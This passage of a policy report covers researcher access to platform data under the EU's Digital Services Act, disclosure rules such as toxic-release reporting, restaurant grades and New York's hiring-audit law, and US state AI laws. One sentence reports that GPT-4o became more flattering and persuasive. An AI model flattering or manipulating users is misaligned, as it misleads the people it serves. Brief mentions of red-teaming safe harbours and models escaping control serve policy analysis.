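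So vetting caused the delay, not platforms' objections, which can't begin until a regulator approves an application. An application filed on the first day would have finished in June even if it had gone through every step in the table. Weller said regulators go through several rounds of questions before they consider approval. They have some reason to be careful, since a platform may challenge the first request in court and a leak could discredit the whole system.

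The tests also favour large universities with lawyers and security staff. Applicants have to meet international standards for data security and apply separately for each platform they want to study. Klinger and colleagues write that researchers must document their funding before they apply for data, while funders usually want to know that a project will get its data before they pay for it.

Goanta and Iamnitchi still defend strict vetting, writing that as citizens they would be disappointed if such sensitive data were available without strong safeguards. Their application did little to show whether the safeguards were too strict, because it had real gaps. Now that regulators have published guidance, their treatment of well-prepared applications will be a better test.

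### How platforms handle requests for public data

More researchers have obtained public data, for which the platforms vet applicants themselves. The DSA40 Collaboratory, a German project, collects researchers' reports of how their applications went. Of the 46 applications it had tracked when Wired published its story in July 2026, platforms had approved 20 and rejected 14. TikTok had approved 11 of 13, while X had rejected 11 of 23. Bruns's *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (2026) reports that in March the project's staff said X rejected about three-quarters of applications. That figure may cover only the applications X had decided.

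Researchers report to the tracker voluntarily, and its coordinator, LK Seiling, thinks the true rejection rate is probably higher. TikTok's own reports, which Klinger and colleagues cite, also suggest this. The tracker gives TikTok an approval rate of 85%, but the company reported accepting 34% of applications in the second half of 2024 and 76% in the first half of 2025. YouTube's rate rose from 33% to 61% over the same period. Average waits in the tracker were 69 days for X and 32 for TikTok.

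TikTok told Wired that it had approved 130 applications in the EU in the second half of 2025, ten times as many as the tracker had recorded for TikTok in total. It said that more than 1,500 research teams had received access to its tools, and that each could collect up to 100,000 video and comment records a day. Duncan Allen of Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a non-profit in Germany, said that caps like this can make it "impossible to study anything at scale". Under TikTok's cap, a team would need at least 100 days to collect ten million comments. That would be too slow to detect manipulation during an election campaign, though it might be acceptable for a later history of the election.

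The approval rates also don't show whether platforms had good reasons for their rejections. Collaboratory staff said some platforms rejected applications on grounds the DSA rules out and asked for information it doesn't require. Others may have correctly rejected projects that had nothing to do with systemic risks in the EU. A public list of reasons for rejection would help, but TikTok's and YouTube's reports don't include one.

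### The fine on X

The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA. It has accepted binding promises instead, as in June 2025, when AliExpress, a Chinese shopping site, agreed to changes that included better access for researchers.

In July 2024 the European Commission preliminarily found that X was failing to give researchers access to its public data. It reached the same preliminary finding about Meta and TikTok on 24 October 2025 (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). A company can reply to a preliminary finding before the Commission imposes any fine. Meta told Wired that its Content Library and API are its most comprehensive research tools so far, and TikTok said it considers its own tools compliant.

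In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for "unnecessary barriers" to research. X appealed in February 2026, calling the investigation "incomplete and superficial". That summer, the Commission accepted a plan in which X promised to improve how it screens researchers, provide data free of charge, decide faster and lift restrictions on scraping, the automatic copying of web pages. X got six months to make these changes, until around the start of 2027.

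If X keeps these promises, European researchers will regain much of what they lost when it began charging for its API in 2023. Allen called the plan "a step in the right direction" but wanted more detail about how X would judge applicants. The fine seems to have had some effect, since X had two years after the preliminary finding to offer such changes but did so only after the Commission fined it.

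Researchers have also gone to court. DRI and the Society for Civil Rights applied to X in April 2024 for data about political debate before Germany's federal election. X rejected the request in November, and DRI sued in February 2025, the month of the election. The court ruled that X should have granted access. X then denied DRI data for a study of Hungary's election, and a Berlin court said DRI should have sued in Ireland. DRI won on appeal, but Allen said the group has to decide whether a lawsuit is worthwhile every time it wants data. Peers notes that EU case law has not yet settled whether individuals can enforce the DSA in court.

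### Privacy and trade secrets

Platforms argued that their data was too sensitive to share and that researchers would handle it carelessly. Weller pointed out that some of the same companies sell data to paying customers. That weakens their argument, but sharing data with researchers could still harm users. A record of everything someone watched could reveal an illness or a political opinion, and a university can leak data just as a company can.

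Researchers also don't need users' consent. They can rely on the public interest or another legal basis for using personal data, provided they assess the risks and limit what they collect. The regulation states that Article 40 gives platforms a legal obligation to share the data specified in a reasoned request, so a platform can't refuse simply by saying that EU privacy law forbids it.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, has only partly clarified how this should work. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), adopted in final form on 17 September 2026, cover matters such as feeds, advertising and children, but have no section on researchers' access to data. Its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), from April, are more relevant. The EDPB's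 factsheet on the draft, *Scientific research* (2026), explains that more flexible rules apply to genuine scientific research with appropriate safeguards. Regulators will still have to decide how much data is proportionate for each project.

Companies also worry that a researcher might pass their trade secrets to a rival. The DSA excludes applicants with a commercial interest in the project, and regulators can keep the most valuable data inside a secure environment. But a researcher could still remember what they saw and later take a job with a competitor. This risk is probably small for feeds, since Narayanan found that platforms' algorithms closely resemble one another.

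### Security and the duty to publish

The security objection is stronger, because vetted researchers must publish their results and spammers can read them. A study of what a spam filter misses might be as useful to a spammer as the filter's instructions. The regulation lets a platform offer other information when documents would expose a serious weakness. Researchers also have "a reasonable period" to publish after finishing a project, which could give the platform time to fix a fault first, as in coordinated disclosure.

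For some findings, a delay won't be enough. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that ordinary journal articles may not suit research on the most sensitive data. But if a team can't share its data or describe all its methods, other scientists can't properly check its conclusions. One answer would be to let a second vetted team repeat the analysis in the same secure environment.

### Does access to data lead to censorship?

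Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee released the Commission's decision against X and called it a "secret censorship ruling". Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* notes that the DSA requires publication of such decisions anyway. The part about Article 40 concerned X's restrictions on who could study its public data, and providing that data doesn't require X to remove any posts.

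The rest of the DSA helps explain the committee's concern. The Commission says researchers' findings can help it enforce the law, which requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, including "negative effects on civic discourse". That phrase is so vague that an official could use a study of lawful but unpopular opinions to press a platform to suppress them. The law also steers researchers towards harms the EU has already named, because their projects must concern a systemic risk.

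But the list of risks also includes harm to freedom of expression. Researchers can request archives of the posts a platform removed, and could use them to show that it removed lawful opinions, perhaps because a government asked. Someone who suspects officials and platforms of censorship therefore has good reason to want this data. The danger comes mainly from the power to demand changes to moderation, and closing the data would leave that power in place while making its use harder to see.

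### What Britain might do differently

A British taskforce proposed a different combination of methods in September 2026. *Final report* (Gardener, 2026) summarizes its three recommendations. The first is clearer legal guidance for researchers who scrape public pages. The second is common standards for data donation, in which users share what a platform showed them. The third, and most ambitious, is an independent body, created by law, that would accredit researchers and manage secure access to platforms' data.

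Such a body might save time if it accredited researchers once and ran one secure environment for data from several platforms. It would also know more about platforms' data than a university applying for the first time. But it could become another bottleneck if it had too few staff, as Ireland's experience suggests.

Scraping and donation reduce that risk because neither requires a platform's approval. The experiments on X's feed similarly used browser extensions. Donated data can show what volunteers saw but not the results of a company's A/B tests, so researchers would still need the new body for those.

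The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 already lets ministers write rules that require platforms to give researchers information about online safety. Boutopoulou, the taskforce report's lead author, notes that the government expects protections like those in Meta's American settlement to reach British teenagers too. If they do, comparing teenagers' platform use before and after the change would be a good first task for researchers under the new rules, but they would need data from before the rules took effect.

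### Researchers' protection in the United States

US federal law gives researchers no comparable right to platforms' data. A group of senators proposed one in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, first in 2021 and again in 2023. The National Science Foundation would have reviewed projects, but neither version became law.

American lawsuits have mostly concerned what researchers can do without a platform's permission. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that academics who planned to test hiring websites for discrimination, using fake job-seekers' profiles, would not violate the Act merely by breaking the websites' terms of service. In 2022 an appeals court held that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably didn't violate it either. But a lower court then found that hiQ, the company doing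 the scraping, had broken its contract with LinkedIn, and hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment. An academic who scrapes public pages is therefore unlikely to go to prison, but could still lose an account or face an expensive lawsuit.

A safe harbour would protect researchers who followed set rules, such as removing personal details and reporting faults to the company first. Computer security already has a limited one: in 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it wouldn't clearly cover someone testing a feed for political bias.

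*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, similarly proposes that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith. Testers often have to ask for things that the terms of service forbid, such as instructions for a crime, to find out whether the model will supply them, and the company's automatic filters can't tell these testers from abusers.

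A safe harbour would probably help honest researchers much more than abusers. People who scrape profiles for fraud already break the rules and try not to get caught, whereas a university's lawyers may stop a project over a threatening letter. Companies would still need some way to check who is a researcher, since an abuser might falsely claim to be one.

### Has access led to misuse or corrections?

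By mid-September 2026, regulators had not approved any requests for non-public data under Article 40, so nobody could have misused data obtained that way. The absence of misuse so far is therefore no evidence that the safeguards work.

Public data provides a better test, since TikTok alone has given hundreds of teams access. TikTok and Meta mentioned no misuse by approved researchers when they replied to Wired. This is only weak evidence that none occurred, because the story was about access rather than abuse, and a platform might not notice if a researcher shared data after downloading it.

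There is also no clear example of a study based on Article 40 data that led a platform to correct a harmful ranking system. The main corrections so far, such as the promises from AliExpress and X, concern access to data. Even a successful study might not produce a visible correction, since a company can change its feed without saying why.

In the Romanian case, TikTok took action against more than 27,000 fake accounts that had promoted Georgescu and an allied party, but said it did not know who ran the network. Iamnitchi believes her team might have identified who created and profited from the content. Because the team applied almost a year after the vote, its findings could only have helped with later elections.

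## Do rules that force companies to publish reports reduce harm?

Like researchers' findings, the reports that companies have to publish about themselves reduce harm only if the company, its customers or a regulator acts on them. Economists have had decades to study two American disclosure rules, one on toxic chemicals and one on restaurant hygiene. Rules about algorithms are much newer, and most of the evidence so far is about whether companies publish anything useful.

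### Factories' toxic releases

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory. Factories that handle more than a set amount of certain chemicals must report each year how much they release into the air, water and soil, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. The inventory doesn't limit how much a factory may release. It covered 581 chemicals when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, reviewed it in *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities*.

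Releases reported to the US Toxics Release Inventory fell by nearly half between 1988 and the late 1990s, and publicity seems to have contributed. In 1988, a year before the first figures came out, the chemical company Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90%. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than their competitors did.

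Factories supply the figures themselves, however, and often estimate them. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the factories' figures with readings from the EPA's pollution monitors, which did not always show the large falls in air emissions that factories reported. They also tested both sets of numbers against Benford's law, a pattern found in many collections of real measurements, in which about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. People who guess or invent numbers seldom reproduce this pattern. For lead and nitric acid, the monitors' readings fitted it but the factories' figures did not, which could mean that factories estimated carelessly or reported false figures.

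Some errors in the inventory make factories look worse than they are. Reporters at ProPublica thought they had found dangerous emissions that the authorities had ignored for years, then learned that the data were wrong. The inventory also measures releases in pounds, so a factory can improve its total by cutting a large amount of a fairly mild chemical while releasing just as much of a highly toxic one. And factories faced stricter Clean Air Act limits in the same period, so they would have cut some emissions without any publicity.

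Even accurate totals can be interpreted in different ways. On 21 August 2025 the EPA announced its figures for 2023 under the headline *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025). The same day, Borst (2025), in *EPA*, reported that releases had risen by 2% in a year, to 3.35 billion pounds. Both were right, because releases were also 21% lower than about a decade earlier. The inventory probably led to real reductions in its first years, but nobody knows how large they were.

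### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed viewers hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants post their latest hygiene inspection grade in the window. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but customers had not seen the results.

Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, the working version of their 2003 article, found that restaurant inspection scores rose by about 5% after the grades appeared in January 1998. A restaurant's score had made no difference to its revenue before then, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more than a B. Inspectors might have become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also checked hospital records. Admissions for food-related illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

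Nearly 30 places around the world later adopted grades, and officials or commentators cited the hospital finding in 61% of the debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. Ho and his colleagues had planned to measure hospital admissions in their own randomized trial of grades in Seattle, but calculated that admissions varied so much that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect. This made them wonder why the effect had been so clear in Los Angeles.

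Ho and colleagues expanded the data from five years to 26 and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began. Admissions there fell sharply as the outbreak ended. Suppose, with invented numbers, that admissions fell by 30% in Los Angeles and 10% in the rest of the state. The original method would attribute the 20-point difference to the grades. But if admissions also fell by 30% in nearby counties without grades, the difference can't be attributed to grading. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to other southern counties that had not introduced grades, they found nearly the same apparent effect.

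In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) confirmed that the decline was pronounced compared with central and northern California but insignificant compared with the rest of the south. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties, and a restaurant chain might well clean all its kitchens at once. But this effect can't explain why admissions had been falling since 1994, when no restaurant in the area had a grade to display.

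Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results for inspection scores and revenue. The grades therefore probably changed where people ate and how hard restaurants worked for an A, but there is no good evidence that fewer people became ill. Hygiene may also have improved less than the scores did, since the Transparency Policy Project notes some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time.

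### Who has to respond

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil used the restaurant grades as their model of "targeted transparency" in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They argue that a disclosure rule works only if people get information they understand when they are making a choice, and it matters enough to change that choice. The company must then notice that it is losing customers or reputation, and find it cheaper to improve than to accept the loss. If any of these steps fails, the company can publish everything the law requires and carry on as before.

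The grades met the first condition unusually well because customers could see the letter in a restaurant's window and go next door instead. Few people would choose where to live by reading the Toxics Release Inventory, but investors, journalists and campaigners did read it, and companies cared what they thought. The lack of a demonstrated effect on illness weakens the case for grades as a health measure, but doesn't refute this account of why companies respond.

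### Hiring software in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 tried to give job applicants something similar. Since July 2023, employers that use certain software to screen applicants have had to get it independently audited every year, post a summary of the audit online and tell applicants about the software. The audit compares results by sex and race. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass the screening. The women's "impact ratio" is their pass rate divided by the men's, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

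In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the audits as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer (*Null Compliance*, 2024).

| Employers | Number checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| **All** | **391** | **18** | **13** |

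These numbers don't show that the other 373 employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers software only if the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's decision. Two employers can use identical software, and one can avoid the audit by saying that its managers give slightly more weight to interviews. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is hiding one, has decided that it doesn't need one, or doesn't use such software at all. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

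Employers with bad results also have good reason not to post them. A ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue for discrimination under federal law, whereas the city's fines are at most $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 a year. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) thought many, if not most, tools on the market would fall below it. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

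By November 2024, after searching for more than a year, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although nearly all of these companies use software to manage applications. Many audits also left out applicants whose sex or race the employer didn't know, which can hide a disparity. For example, suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women passed, so that the women's pass rate divided by the men's was 0.9. Suppose another 100 applicants didn't state their sex, and 30 of the 60 men among them passed but only 8 of the 40 women. With everyone included, the ratio would be 0.76.

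The city's enforcement did little to correct these problems. New York State's comptroller reviewed it in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city department had found one problem in 32 companies' posted audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, which include better training and demonstrations of the software.

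The law changed some employers' behaviour. One told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found others that had stopped even without enforcement. Whether this helped applicants depends on how fairly people make the same decisions, and the law doesn't require employers to publish anything about that.

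### TikTok's rabbit holes

The DSA relies less on the public to respond. Each year the largest platforms must assess how their services might contribute to systemic risks, take measures to reduce them, pay for an independent audit and publish reports. They can remove confidential material from the published reports but must give regulators the full versions.

TikTok acknowledged in its 2025 report that its feed might show people many similar videos, and that this could harm their well-being even if each video was within the rules. But the report revealed little about the size of the problem, as Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*. TikTok rated this risk together with several others, such as excessive use, and concluded that its safeguards had reduced the overall risk from "Medium-High" to "Medium".

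The evidence for that rating was the number of videos TikTok had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But TikTok's main safeguard, which it calls dispersion, breaks up runs of similar videos that its rules allow. The number of removals doesn't show how often a user gets five permitted videos in a row about the same distressing subject. TikTok also reported how many people used its controls, but not whether the controls changed what they saw.

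TikTok has had a way to measure this. In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, Martin (2026) recounts a Bloomberg report that the company once used about 10% of its users as a control group, withholding from them changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. Comparing that group's feeds with everyone else's would have shown how well the changes worked.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. On 6 November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had neither properly assessed the risk this poses nor done enough to reduce it. Officials told reporters that TikTok's dispersion of similar videos was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that tapping "not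 interested" stopped working after a while.

The Commission had gathered much of the evidence itself by obtaining TikTok's internal documents and data, running its own tests and analysing about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". TikTok's risk assessments also helped by showing that the company already knew about some of the dangers. But the public report alone could not have established that TikTok's safeguards failed.

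Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". In February, TikTok had told Gizmodo that an earlier finding about addictive features such as endless scrolling was "categorically false and entirely meritless" (*EU Says TikTok's Addictive Design Likely Violates the Law*). TikTok can examine the evidence, but other people can't yet judge who is right, partly because the Commission keeps its exact test methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them. X gave a similar reason for hiding its spam rules. A regulator's secrecy does less damage if the accused company can challenge the results, but independent scientists still can't repeat the tests.

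The investigation began in February 2024, and this was the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok, according to the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026). The Commission closed the first, about TikTok's archive of advertisements, by accepting binding promises in December 2025. None of the five has yet led to a fine. The Commission wants TikTok to stop treating viewing time as a sign of what people want and to give more weight to their stated preferences. In September it proposed a law that would stop platforms from relying only on engagement when they recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation had directly inspired that rule, so the inquiry may affect other companies before it changes TikTok's feed.

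### Who audits the auditors?

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their protection of children with the European Commission's guidelines, which suggests that a common standard at least changes what companies write. But Scott and Jahangir point out that the reports and audits don't establish whether users are safe. For example, TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear how many it had missed.

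Platforms pay their own auditors, so auditors who want to keep a client have some reason to be lenient. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a random group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than those under the usual system to pass a factory that exceeded the limit. Their factories also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, probably because the state regulator now had accurate readings to act on.

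Paid auditors don't always side with their clients. The pornography site Pornhub refused again this year to check every visitor's age, arguing that checks would threaten adults' privacy and send people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Regulators learned where to look from an honest audit, but Pornhub didn't change after the first adverse rating.

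### What American states require of AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about a seventeenth of that to train Kimi K2.5. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of those assessments and of any outside evaluators' role. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could die.

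A company can remove whatever is necessary from its report to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. These are reasonable grounds, but the company first decides what meets them, and readers can't easily challenge the removal of text they have never seen.

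New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires companies to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 will also require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such state requirement according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Gujarat experiment suggests that these audits will be more useful if someone other than the developer chooses the auditor and checks the work.

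Neither California's law nor New York's requires developers to publish their training algorithms or the rewards they use. Another California law, AB 2013, requires a general summary of training data, but not a description of how the developer used it. An Illinois auditor might need to see training records to check a developer's safety claims, but that wouldn't make the records public.

These laws also don't cover many of the faults that outsiders have found. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes control. It therefore would not have required OpenAI to explain why GPT-4o became more flattering or more persuasive.

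California can fine a company for breaking the promises in its framework, but the company writes those promises itself. This gives it a reason to keep them vague, much as Local Law 144 gives employers a reason to describe their software as unimportant. The California law's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk may do more good, especially alongside its protection for whistleblowers, because employees can compare public claims with what the company knows. The law is less than a year old, which is too new for anyone to know whether it has prevented any harm.

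### When publishing changes conduct

Companies responded most clearly when outsiders could compare them on a simple result and penalize a bad one. Every restaurant in Los Angeles got a grade from an inspector it had not hired, and restaurants that got a B lost customers. Factories chose their own estimates, which made the inventory less reliable, but investors could still punish the companies with the largest totals. New York's employers could decide that they didn't need an audit, or withhold a bad one. TikTok could choose both the measure and the rating, and regulators had to gather better evidence before they could challenge either.

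This kind of disclosure doesn't require a company to reveal its methods. A restaurant can display its grade and keep its recipes secret, and an employer can post an impact ratio without publishing its software. TikTok could publish the share of its users who were shown more than ten videos about self-harm or extreme dieting in an hour, with and without its safeguards. Parents and regulators could use those figures to compare TikTok with Instagram, and the figures would be of little help to spammers or competitors.

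Companies would try to improve the figure in the easiest way, perhaps by defining extreme dieting so narrowly that few videos qualify. Someone independent would have to set the definitions and check the results with test accounts or donated data. Regulators would also need to penalize a company whose figure stayed bad, because teenagers are much less likely to leave an app over a statistic than diners are to avoid a restaurant with a B grade in its window.
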